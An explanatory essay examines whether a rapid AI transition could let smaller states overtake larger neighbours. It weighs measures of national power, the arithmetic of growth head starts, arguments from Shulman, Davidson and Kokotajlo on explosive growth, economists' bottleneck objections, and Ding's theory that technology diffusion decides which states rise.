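# Could a rapid AI transition let smaller states overtake larger neighbours?

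## What national power is, and what it means to overtake a neighbour

National power is a state's ability to get its way with other states. It has long depended heavily on population, since people supply the labour that produces wealth and the soldiers who fight. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study from Harvard University's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would bring a new industrial revolution in which population size would matter less. They predicted that small countries with a significant edge in the technology "will punch far above their weight".

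The economic argument is that if machines take over work that people now do, a state's output depends less on how many workers it has. The military argument is that AI gives weak states some capabilities that only rich ones could afford. Allen and Chan thought these would include long-range precision strikes by adapted delivery drones, and hacking campaigns that now need many skilled people. The military argument supports their prediction less than it seems to, because weapons that anyone can buy help the weak against the strong but give a small state no edge over a neighbour that buys more of them. To overtake that neighbour, the small state needs something that the neighbour lacks, gets later or uses badly.

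Paul Scharre (2026), who writes on military technology, used the phrase about weight after the American conflict with Iran. He argued that cheap drones and AI now give smaller states and armed groups a chance against a power that long relied on its technical lead. His claim is about the ability to do harm, which is only one part of power. Iran could do harm without overtaking the United States on any measure.

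### Power as a comparison

Political scientists have never settled on a definition of power. Robert Dahl famously defined it in 1957 as the ability of A to get B to do what B otherwise would not. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains that this definition makes power relational, meaning that a state can have power only over another state. The definition also makes power very hard to measure, because nobody can observe what B would have done if A had left it alone. Most scholars therefore count resources instead, assuming that states with more money and arms get their way more often.

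Relative power is what one state can do to another, or withhold from it, judged by comparing the two rather than by the absolute strength of either. It can shift while both states grow. In an invented example, two neighbours have 10 million and 60 million people, and each produces 20,000 dollars a year per person, so their economies are worth 200 billion and 1,200 billion dollars. If the smaller economy grows at 10 per cent a year and the larger at 3 per cent, after ten years they reach about 520 billion and 1,610 billion dollars. The gap has widened from 1,000 billion to about 1,090 billion dollars, but the smaller economy has grown from a sixth of the size of its neighbour's to nearly a third.

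Joshua Shifrinson and Michael Beckley debated which of these two facts matters more in a published exchange on China's rise and American decline (2012–13). Beckley had disputed the view that the United States was declining because China was rising. Shifrinson objected that Beckley relied on the absolute gap between the two countries, which was growing. He argued that theory and history supported giving more weight to the relative distribution of capabilities, which was shifting against the United States. Their debate was about great powers, but the arithmetic is the same for any two countries. The absolute gap still matters because it shows how much more the larger state could spend if it chose to.

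An economy's doubling time is about seven years at 10 per cent growth and 23 years at 3 per cent. Suppose that after the ten years in the example the larger neighbour also begins to grow at 10 per cent. The smaller state's output then stays at nearly a third of its neighbour's for as long as both grow at that rate. At these rates, a ten-year head start is not enough for the smaller state to catch up in total output. Faster growth could make it enough, but economists dispute whether AI can bring such growth.

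Overtaking means that a smaller state passes a larger neighbour on a stated measure: total output, output per person or military strength. The choice of measure is essential, because Luxembourg passed France and Germany on output per person long ago and threatens neither. A state can also compete with a larger one without matching its total output. Jennifer Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, compared the resources of an agreed list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 with those of the leading state of the day. Many competed vigorously with the leader despite having only a quarter or a third of its output. The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 per cent of American output, yet it preoccupied the United States for decades.

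Lind was looking for the threshold at which a country becomes a great power, so her evidence does not show whether her result holds for a smaller pair of neighbours. Great powers usually have distance, allies or strategic depth, and a small state with a long land border may have none of them. Her other finding applies more readily to smaller states: a state can cross the threshold on one measure of power and stay well below it on another. Japan and Germany, for example, have economies of great-power size today but seem unlikely to build the armed forces to match.

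### Three measures of the same pair

The simplest measure of a state's resources is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP is an appealing measure because a state can turn money into almost anything else, including weapons.

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is a standard alternative among scholars of war. It averages a state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Three of the six components are counts of people, so the index is weighted heavily towards populous states.

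Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argued that both measures count what a state has but leave out what it must spend merely to keep going. A contest turns instead on net resources, meaning what a state has left to use against others after feeding, policing and protecting its own population. Robert Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, gives two reasons for this. First, a populous and poor country must devote most of its output to basic welfare and order. A government such as North Korea's can squeeze its citizens harder than most, but it risks unrest if it goes too far. Second, a dollar of military spending buys more capability in a country with productive workers, good laboratories and existing technology.

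Ideally one would weigh each state's resources against its costs, but the data do not exist for enough countries and years. Beckley therefore proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person as a substitute. This measure still counts total output but gives extra weight to output per person, as a rough allowance for low upkeep costs and high efficiency.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Here are the same two populations, with the smaller state now much richer:

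| | Smaller state | Larger neighbour | Smaller divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 60 million | 0.17 |
| Output per person | $80,000 | $20,000 | 4 |
| Total output | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 0.67 |
| Total output × output per person (quadrillions) | 64 | 24 | 2.7 |

The smaller state has two thirds of its neighbour's output but 2.7 times the neighbour's score on Beckley's proxy. Only the ratio matters, because the score has no meaningful unit. A CINC comparison would also need figures for steel, energy and troops, but the neighbour starts with six times the smaller state's share on the total-population component.

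A smaller state needs less of a lead in output per person to pass a larger neighbour on Beckley's proxy than in total output. If *N* is population and *y* is output per person, total output is *N* × *y* and Beckley's proxy is *N* × *y*². If the neighbour has *k* times the population, the smaller state passes it in total output once its output per person is more than *k* times as high, and on Beckley's proxy once it is more than √*k* times as high. For a neighbour with six times the population, the two thresholds are 6 and about 2.4. In the growth example above, where both states began equally rich, a smaller state that kept growing at 10 per cent while its neighbour grew at 3 per cent would pass it on Beckley's proxy after about 14 years and in total output after about 27.

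Goods and labour usually cost less in poorer countries, so economists often convert incomes at purchasing power parity, that is, by what the money buys at home. If prices in the larger neighbour were half those in the smaller state, the neighbour's 20,000 dollars per person would buy as much as 40,000 dollars does in the smaller state. The neighbour's output would then be 2.4 trillion dollars, three times the smaller state's, and the smaller state's score on Beckley's proxy would fall from 2.7 times the neighbour's to two thirds of it. Parity prices suit soldiers' pay and locally made shells, which are cheap in a poor country, while market exchange rates suit imported chips and aircraft, which cost the world price. *Economic capability 2035* (2026), part of a national power index from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, uses parity prices for what it calls the "Beckley formula",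 and gives the result a weight of only 0.83 per cent in the whole index.

### How the measures fare against past disputes

According to Reardon's review, Beckley tested the three measures in several ways, starting with long rivalries between great powers in which gross and net measures disagreed. Nineteenth-century China looks like a superpower by GDP and CINC, ahead of Britain, even though Britain defeated it in the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60. By Beckley's proxy, Britain had three times China's power in 1870. The proxy also fits events better for Germany and Russia before the First World War, for Japan and China from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, and for the United States and the Soviet Union. Of these rivalries, Japan and China's is the closest to that of a small state beside a large one, though Japan was itself a great power for much of that time.

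Hand-picked rivalries can make a theory look stronger than it is, so Beckley also used a large data set of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The side with the higher score on his proxy prevailed in 70 per cent of the disputes, compared with 64 per cent for GDP and 64 per cent for CINC. He also substituted his proxy for GDP or CINC in earlier studies to see whether their statistical models then fitted the data better.

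Reardon finds the case studies by far the most convincing part. He argues that the net measure's gain on disputes is real, but small for a critic who called the gross measures logically unsound, and that it doesn't explain why such flawed measures do so well. His explanation is that net and gross measures differ mainly for large, poor states such as Russia and China, and disputes involving those two make up a large share of the cases in which the net measure does better. For other states, GDP may do perfectly well.

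Despite this criticism, the proxy is still useful for comparing some pairs of neighbours. The Netherlands and Germany are about equally rich per person, so GDP and Beckley's proxy rank them in the same order, and the choice of measure hardly matters. It matters when the larger neighbour is populous and much poorer per person, as in the invented pair. Even then, the 70 per cent figure means that the side with the higher score failed to prevail in three out of ten disputes, so a state that has only just moved ahead on the proxy has no strong reason to be confident.

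Reardon also wanted to know how such balances change over time, a question Beckley's article mostly does not address. The exception is its discussion of the Soviet Union, which seemed to be gaining on the United States by gross measures but was in long decline by net measures. The Soviet Union spent 2 to 3 per cent of its GDP on military research and still lagged a generation or more in fifteen of the twenty most critical military technologies.

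AI could weaken the proxy in a way that we can't detect from past disputes. Output per person works in Beckley's formula because it has usually gone together with skilled workers and strong research institutions. Allen and Chan warned that automation might leave developed countries with something like the "resource curse", the problems of states that live off oil or minerals rather than their people's work. A small state that earned most of its income from data centres could have a very high output per person without the broad skills that figure is supposed to indicate.

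### The technology and its present pace

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, can serve most sectors of an economy and keeps improving. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, argues that broad technical advances and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant navigation that let ships determine their longitude. Countries that had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them.

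Such a technology can change how states rank as well as strengthen them all, because it changes the value of what each already has. Daniels and Chang made this argument about the United States and China in *National Power After AI* (2021), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They note that railways were a windfall for countries rich in the raw materials for steel. Allen and Chan think AI will make a large population less valuable. But Daniels and Chang suggest that algorithms that need a lot of data may favour states that already monitor and catalogue their citizens. If so, a large population could become more valuable, because a government with more citizens can collect more data.

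Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, is the newest candidate for a basic resource of national power. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether it will become decisive. The answer depends largely on how much of people's work AI can do. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, a state could increase its capacity for such work by adding compute rather than citizens. Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and some doubt that present methods will lead to it.

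By February 2026, according to Pruet and colleagues, the largest AI models had taken more than ten billion times as much computing to build as the largest of 2010, and performance had improved steadily as computing grew. Since autumn 2024 developers have also been able to improve performance by letting a model use more computing to reason before it answers. By early 2026 a single system could write software, solve some advanced mathematical problems and forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Roughly one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, and the United States alone had more than five million specialised AI chips in use.

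Self-sustaining acceleration would go further, with AI speeding up research, including research on AI, so much that each advance brought the next one sooner. To illustrate a large speed-up, Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, and submarines designed to stay hidden for their whole service life could become detectable before the last of them first went on patrol.

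The evidence to early 2026 points to a different kind of growth. The gains that Pruet and colleagues describe came with enormous increases in computing and investment, which is not what one would expect if the process had begun to feed itself. They also judged that AI's output, though vast, had not yet qualitatively changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. Factories similarly first used electricity just to replace a central steam engine. By October 2026 that judgement was eight months old, and the field changes quickly enough that it may be out of date. It also concerns the power of states, where effects would show late, so it cannot rule out that acceleration has begun inside the laboratories.

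## The case that an early start outweighs size

One view is that timing would matter more than size in a rapid AI transition. A state that began growing fast a few years earlier than a larger neighbour could pass it in total output before the neighbour's own fast growth began, and might then stay ahead.

The argument is that the supply of workers limits growth today. A country can build factories faster than it can raise workers, so each new factory has fewer people to run it and adds less output. With AGI, and robots for physical work, a country could manufacture workers too. Its output would buy chips and robots, which would produce more output to buy still more of them.

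Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found a precedent for this loop. For most of the past 10,000 years, he argued, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. AI that replaced people in both production and research would restore the loop. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate would rise as the economy got larger.

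The faster economies grow, the more output a state loses by starting a year late. A one-year lag leaves it with about 2 per cent less output than it would otherwise have had if growth is 2 per cent a year, and with half as much if output doubles every year. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* (2026), an essay about poor countries rather than small ones, compares this to a descent in the Tour de France, where the riders stay the same number of seconds apart but the distance between them grows as they all speed up. Britain's output per person was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today.

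### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose that the larger neighbour's economy is *R* times the size of the smaller state's. The smaller state begins to grow at a new rate *g*, while the neighbour carries on at its old rate *h*. After a head start of *H* years, the smaller economy has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*H* and the larger by (1 + *h*)^*H*. The smaller state has overtaken its neighbour in total output once the first number divided by the second is greater than *R*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the condition in a more useful form:

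*H* × [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)] > ln *R*

To overtake its neighbour, the smaller state needs a head start that, multiplied by the gap in growth rates (measured in logarithms), exceeds the logarithm of the size ratio, ln *R*. For a neighbour five times larger, ln *R* is 1.609. If the smaller state grows at 30 per cent a year and the neighbour at 2 per cent, the gap is ln 1.30 − ln 1.02, or about 0.243, so the head start must exceed 1.609 / 0.243, or about 6.6 years.

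Here are the head starts, in years, that a smaller state would need while its neighbour grew at 2 per cent:

| Smaller state's growth per year | Neighbour twice as large | Neighbour five times as large | Neighbour ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.9 | 55.5 | 79.4 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 21.3 | 30.5 |
| 18% | 4.8 | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| 100% (output doubles yearly) | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

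The view is plausible because the head start a smaller state needs grows only with the logarithm of the size gap. Overtaking a neighbour 100 times larger takes only twice the head start needed to overtake one ten times larger. Very fast growth can therefore overcome even a huge size advantage quickly, though ordinary growth would take generations. At 5 per cent, an excellent rate for a rich country, the smaller state needs more than half a century to pass a neighbour five times its size.

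These times are for total output. On Beckley's proxy they would be half as long, as in the earlier example, if both states started equally rich per person and their populations stayed constant.

The formula also applies only until the neighbour's own rapid growth begins. Once both economies grow by 30% a year, the ratio between them stays fixed, as in the earlier example, so a smaller state that is still behind at that point will not overtake while both keep growing at that rate. A four-year head start only cuts the neighbour's advantage from 5 times to 1.9 times, whereas after eight years the initially smaller state's economy is already 1.4 times the size of its neighbour's.

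Accelerating growth loosens this condition. Suppose both states follow the same path of rising growth rates, but the larger neighbour starts some years later. The smaller state keeps growing faster than its neighbour, even after the neighbour has started, until growth stops accelerating. If growth eventually reached a doubling every year, a lead of 2.3 years would be enough to overtake a neighbour five times larger, even if growth had still been slow during those first 2.3 years. This result requires growth to depend on how long ago a state started. If it depends on the size of the economy, as Davidson (2025) assumes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, acceleration favours the larger state.

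### How short a doubling time could be

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about such a transition for some 20 years, expects doubling times much shorter than any in the table. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he based this on how soon each kind of machine could pay for a copy of itself.

For computing, Shulman took the H100, a leading AI chip of the time, which cost about 30,000 dollars and in his estimate did roughly as much calculation as a human brain. If software could make the chip do the job of a worker paid 100 dollars an hour, it would earn its price in 300 hours, which is less than two weeks of running day and night. He conceded that chips would cost more in a rush. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, had revenue of about 70 billion dollars in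 2022 and plant and equipment worth about 100 billion, so it would have to raise its prices substantially to recover the cost of its plants in one year. He thought the value of the chips' work would easily cover the increase.

Shulman made similar estimates for robots and energy. An industrial robot costs 50,000 to 100,000 dollars and, with good enough control software, could replace several factory workers. In equatorial deserts, the best solar panels take about two thirds of a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. With further progress of the kind solar power has already seen, he thought energy supply could double every month. Physics allows growth this fast, since duckweed, which also gathers energy and copies itself, doubles in a couple of days.

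However, an economy's doubling time can be longer than the payback time of one machine. Solar panels also need mines, glassworks, ports and power lines, and growth is limited by the slowest essential part. Davidson's 2025 essay estimates more cautiously that physical capital would double in about a year after AGI. He later added that AI might be well beyond AGI by the time the build-up began, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

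A smaller state whose output doubled every month would pass a neighbour five times its size in about ten weeks. If its output doubled every year, it would take a little over two years, which is still shorter than most parliamentary terms. Shulman remarked that a four- or five-year electoral cycle would be absurd in such a period, as if one British prime minister had governed from 1800 until today.

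### A state that permits what others forbid

A smaller state might get its head start without inventing anything, by allowing construction that its neighbour forbids. Shulman made this argument when his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that anyone would permit so much building. Capturing a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would require construction at hundreds of times today's rates, and the world now struggles to finish a dozen nuclear plants a year.

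Shulman agreed that rich countries often restrict building, and said that legal limits in New York and San Francisco have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of construction. But China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly, he said, and a government that stood to gain enormously would work hard to attract an international company. His example of such a "regulatory haven" was the United Arab Emirates, which has tried to diversify beyond oil by offering businesses favourable conditions. He thought the Emirates would allow the construction if it could multiply their income a hundredfold and the United States was forgoing incomes of a million dollars a head by forbidding it.

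Regulation has held back other technologies, such as nuclear power, but Shulman argued that no country could have gained much by regulating nuclear power more loosely. France got cheap, clean electricity from its reactors, but it couldn't supply the rest of the world, and no country lost the Cold War for lack of civilian nuclear plants. An economy of AI and robots can build more AI and robots and export what it makes. A few places with permissive rules could therefore realise the whole benefit, even if they began as a small part of the world economy.

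Shulman was arguing that national rules would not stop explosive growth, rather than that small states would overtake large ones. His argument applies to a pair of neighbours only if the larger one holds back for long enough. He expected a haven's success to loosen the rules elsewhere, and the smaller state's gains would give its neighbour the strongest reason to copy its policy. If the haven's output doubled yearly, a neighbour with five times its output would have a little over two years to change its policy before being overtaken.

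A haven also needs money and machines. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* considers the similar idea that lightly regulated countries might automate sooner, but argues that the Gulf states could do this far more easily than poor countries. Poor countries pay higher interest rates and save less by replacing low-wage workers. If a haven relied on a foreign company, whatever the company produced there would count towards the haven's output, and the haven could tax the proceeds, but the company's home government might be able to cut off the chips or the AI models.

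Shulman saw the same danger for the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. He said the Dutch should now seek treaty assurances that they will share in the benefits, and should develop enough AI expertise of their own to check that others keep their promises.

Land may be a harder limit than any of these. In Shulman's account, the machine economy grows until it runs short of natural resources, such as room for solar panels or the Earth's capacity to shed heat. He put the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts and human energy use at about 10^13. Harvesting 5 to 10 per cent of that sunlight would multiply energy use by 1,000 to 2,000, which is only ten or eleven doublings. A small, crowded state would reach its limit sooner than a large, sparsely populated one. Shulman noted that Australia and Canada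 have more than a thousand times as much land per person as Singapore. If growth stopped when each state had filled its own territory, size would matter again, in the form of land area.

A state with an early lead might escape this limit by expanding outside its borders. Most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and no state owns the rest of the solar system. Shulman suggested that a robot industry that doubled twelve times in a year would grow 4,096-fold and might occupy the Moon and the asteroids before anyone else arrived. Other states could then match the leader's technology but never its resources. He was discussing leading powers. A small state would need a space programme, and other states would have to choose not to stop it.

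### The small-nation reply to Davidson

The boldest claim for small states came in the discussion under Davidson's 2025 essay on the United States and China, where one reader replied that "even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest of the world" on two conditions. He called *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* his own earlier post, which identifies him as Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress.

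Kokotajlo's first condition was a sizeable head start in the intelligence explosion, his term for self-sustaining acceleration in AI research. On how long the head start had to be, he wrote "Years definitely, months maybe". His second condition was that the rest of the world neither attacked the small nation nor imposed a very strong embargo or blockade. He added that an embargo might fail anyway, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material a state needs before its robot economy can sustain itself.

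He later said more specifically that China, "or even maybe Israel", could outgrow the world with a six-month lead if progress was as fast as in *AI 2027* and there was no war or embargo. His first example was Israel with a six-month lead and 5 per cent of the world's compute, against an American share more than ten times as large. He withdrew it because he thought the United States would use its extra compute to catch up quickly.

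He therefore assumed that Israel already had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that the United States was six months behind, a scenario he called unlikely. He thought Israel could then sell software, drugs, films and consulting to the world, spend the income on minerals and other materials, and convert its factories to make cheap and effective robots. Israel would be months away from covering its desert with fusion reactors and mines while the United States was still converting its first factories. But the rest of the world would eventually catch up unless Israel conquered territory or expanded into space.

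The head-start formula gives the growth rates that Kokotajlo's claim requires. To pass a neighbour five times its size within six months, a state would have to double its output about every eleven weeks. To pass the rest of the world combined in the same time, a state with half a per cent of world output would have to double its output about every 24 days. If its output doubled yearly, passing the rest of the world would take nearly eight years. A short lead in AI research is therefore enough only if physical industry can grow almost as fast as software. Davidson and Kokotajlo have the least evidence for this assumption, though it is where they need evidence most.

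Kokotajlo's withdrawn example also suggests how size could still matter. If a rival with ten times the compute can erase a six-month lead in AI, the relevant size is that of a country's data centres rather than its population. A small state can buy or host a great deal of compute, but it has to do so before the race becomes close.

Davidson's main objection was that foreigners would copy the leader's technology or share in producing it. Kokotajlo answered that people copy at human speed and that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems had replaced human researchers. Secrecy looks much weaker before that point. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he reported that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably penetrated those companies already.

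### What would hold growth down

Most economists doubt that growth will be fast enough for an early start to outweigh size. Their main objection is the Baumol effect. When one part of an economy becomes much more productive, its goods become cheap and its share of spending shrinks, so the parts that improve slowly come to dominate. Farming once made up most of the economy but is now a small part of it, so another leap in farm productivity would do little for total output. If AI makes some work almost free, growth will depend on how productive the remaining work becomes.

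Suppose that every unit of output requires every kind of task in fixed proportions, and that machines take over all tasks except those that now use 20 per cent of the workforce. Moving every worker into the remaining tasks would raise output fivefold at most. A smaller state that automated first could then not overtake a neighbour whose economy was more than five times as large through automation alone, however long the neighbour waited to automate. Real economies are less rigid, because people can buy more of what has become cheap, so this is close to the worst case for the smaller state.

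The model in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* allows for such substitution, and bottlenecks still matter in it. It divides the economy into tasks that either a person or a machine can do:

*Y* = (*K* / *f*)^*f* × (*L* / (1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is labour, and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. As *f* rises, the need for human labour limits output less as the stock of machines grows. Each equal increase in *f* multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, so most of the acceleration comes late. If growth is 2 per cent at today's level of automation and 18 per cent at full automation, it is 6 per cent at the halfway point. A smaller state growing at 6 per cent needs a head start of about 42 years to pass a neighbour five times larger that is still growing at 2 per cent, while one growing at 18 per cent needs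 about 11 years.

Shulman's first answer to the argument from the Baumol effect was that many economists don't keep to the hypothesis that AI can learn any job people can. They say companies will still need managers, marketers or entrepreneurs, but people do all these jobs, so the hypothesis already covers them. When he pressed some of these economists, he found they had been imagining an AI that failed at much of human work, and some later revised their views.

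His second answer was that a small bottleneck would come to dominate spending only after people were already far richer. If the only work AI can't do makes up 1 per cent of the economy, everything else will have become vastly more abundant by the time that work dominates spending. He cited Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who tried to quantify the usual objections in a review and found it hard to make them rule out explosive growth, which Davidson defines as more than 30 per cent a year. Shulman said that to avoid such growth, people would have to barely care about having more of what AI could make, as in his extreme case of a society that wanted nothing except time with the original *Mona Lisa*.

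Shulman argued that if robots lagged behind AI software, AI could guide human workers through physical tasks until there were enough robots. Chip plants take years to build, but he argued that manufacturers expand cautiously because they fear a fall in demand and skilled staff are scarce, and he expected AI to remove both problems. In 2023 TSMC earned 6 per cent of its revenue from AI chips and expected a share in the teens within five years, a forecast he thought too low.

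The objection Shulman took most seriously was that some processes can't be sped up by adding researchers. A crystal may need a fixed number of days to grow, and a trial of a medical treatment may need years. Shulman replied that simulations and many experiments in parallel could avoid much of the waiting. He said he had found no such process that would stop fast growth, though he invited suggestions.

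His answers are persuasive if AI and robots can do everything, since the usual growth models then predict explosive growth too. They are much weaker for the years before that, when people still do a fifth or a third of the work. A smaller state would have to build its lead during those years, unless its neighbour still hadn't started its own transition by the end of them. The bottlenecks could also be worse for one small country than for the world as a whole, because it has to buy most of what it needs from countries that are growing slowly.

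### Growth estimates from 2025 and 2026

Shulman said in 2024 that a transition of this kind was more likely than not to have clearly begun within 20 years. Davidson was less sure in 2021, when he called explosive growth this century "plausible but far from certain" and said stagnation was also plausible. He reported a survey in which every expert was 90 per cent confident that average growth in output per person up to 2100 would stay below 5 per cent a year. The survey included no question about advanced AI.

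Economists have since studied the question more closely, and they still disagree widely. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, which cites Daron Acemoglu's 2025 work, most mainstream economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If only the smaller state gained, it would need 110 years to overtake a neighbour five times its size even at the top of that range, and more than 1,600 years at the bottom. AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of about 5 per cent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and economists expected less. The International Monetary Fund's optimistic scenario for sub-Saharan Africa adds about 4 per cent to output over a decade.

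Models of full automation give very different results. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's (2024) model, growth settles at about 18 per cent a year once machines can do everything. Philip Trammell and Korinek, in a recent review of the theory, conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if machines did no research. In a model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek, growth accelerates without limit within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

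Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions. The lower forecasts allow for regulation, slow uptake and work that machines can't do, while the higher ones mostly show what would follow if those obstacles disappeared. For a smaller state, the lower forecasts are the better guide to the next few years because no country has come near to automating its whole economy, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if one did.

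The recent evidence for a fast transition is mainly about what AI can do, and little of it measures how much more workers or countries produce. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. As an economic sign of the transition, Shulman proposed watching how much the computer industry's revenue grows when the amount of computing doubles. In the past it grew by only about a fifth of a doubling, and he expected that fraction to rise to one or more as AI became able to replace workers.

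Good AI could also take a long time to change an economy. After electric motors worked, they took 40 years to become dominant in American factories. The growth model in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* assumes full automation takes 15 years, a compromise between about five years if the whole economy moved at the speed of software and 30 if it moved at the speed of earlier technologies.

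## The case that institutions and adoption decide

American factories took 40 years to switch to electric motors. During a delay that long, a state can gain on its neighbours by putting a technology to use faster than they do, even if all of them could buy it from the same day.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic leadership passes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy, whether or not that state invented it. He calls this spread "diffusion", a word other writers also use for copying between countries.

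His claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a research institute in Brussels, he said he was asking how technology brought Britain economic leadership, if technology did drive its rise. He said he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

### Wide use against early invention

In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) argues against the view that states rise by dominating a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting monopoly profits until others catch up. He sets out how to distinguish this explanation from one based on adoption. If leading sectors decide which states rise, a country's gains should come soon after a breakthrough and mostly from a few industries. If adoption decides, the gains should come after a long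 delay and from many industries, and they should go to the country that uses the technology most, even if another country leads in inventing it.

Wide use of a technology can add more to a country's output than a highly successful new industry. If an industry that makes 5 per cent of a country's output doubles its production with the same resources, total output rises by about 5 per cent. A technology that makes every industry 10 per cent more productive adds twice as much. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding said that technologies like electricity are special because nearly every sector could use them.

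Ding gives most weight to "skill infrastructure", the schools, courses and associations that widen the pool of ordinary engineers who can fit a technology to a particular factory or office. A few inventors can produce a steam engine, but a country needs thousands of mechanics to install, adapt and maintain its engines. In the first industrial revolution, many British mechanics learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and computer science degrees later served the same purpose for computers.

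*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of the book and a reply by Ding. Two reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, objected that Ding should say in advance which arrangements will work, rather than infer it afterwards from the countries that succeeded. Otherwise, a government could accept his theory and still not know what to build. Ding agreed that he had not specified the best arrangements. He answered that their form changes from one technology to the next, but that they always serve to broaden engineering knowledge and make it systematic. He also suggested that decentralised systems might do this best because they respond faster when the demand for skills shifts.

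### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's first case is Britain in the first industrial revolution. The usual leading-sector account explains Britain's rise by its dominance of cotton textiles and the profits from exporting them. Ding gives more weight to iron and iron machinery, which spread across the economy, and argues that British growth surged late, as mechanisation became common. He attributes Britain's advantage to its supply of skilled mechanics. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, summarises Ding as saying that trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

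During the second industrial revolution, in the late nineteenth century, Germany had the more celebrated science and led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the most productive economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which are made precisely enough to fit any copy of a product. American manufacturers spread these methods through many industries, and American colleges and workshops trained plenty of average mechanical engineers to run them. Ding argues from this case that a country can lead in science and in a major new industry and still end up less productive than one that uses ordinary technology throughout its economy.

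The third case is Japan's failed challenge to the United States. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its dominance of consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan's leading industries grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, but its catch-up in productivity stalled in the 1990s. Ding attributes this to American firms using computers more widely, especially in services, and having more people trained to put them to use. Wei and Solingen regard the case as strong support for Ding, because the leading-sector theory predicted a change of leadership that did not happen.

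David Kang, also in the review roundtable, offered the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people. He put its population at about a third of America's and concluded that it would have needed three times America's output per person to draw level. Ding replied that the proportion was about half and that he judges power by size and efficiency together, as Beckley does. He wrote that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total output reached 71 per cent.

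Those two percentages can't be in the same prices. A country with half of America's population and 85 per cent of its output per person would have about 43 per cent of its total output. The 71 per cent figure probably comes from market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. On Beckley's proxy, Japan would have scored about 36 per cent of the American figure at purchasing power parity and roughly the same as the United States at market rates. Kang's objection is therefore strong at parity prices, where Japan was never close. Japan is also a poor test of adoption, because its smaller population would have kept it behind in total output even if its firms had used computers as well as American ones did.

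All three cases concern great powers. Ding says every country he studied ranked among the top six of its day in power resources. His thesis relied on such cases alone, but the book also tests statistically, across a wider range of countries, whether those with better skill infrastructure in software engineering computerised more. Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence in Ding's favour.

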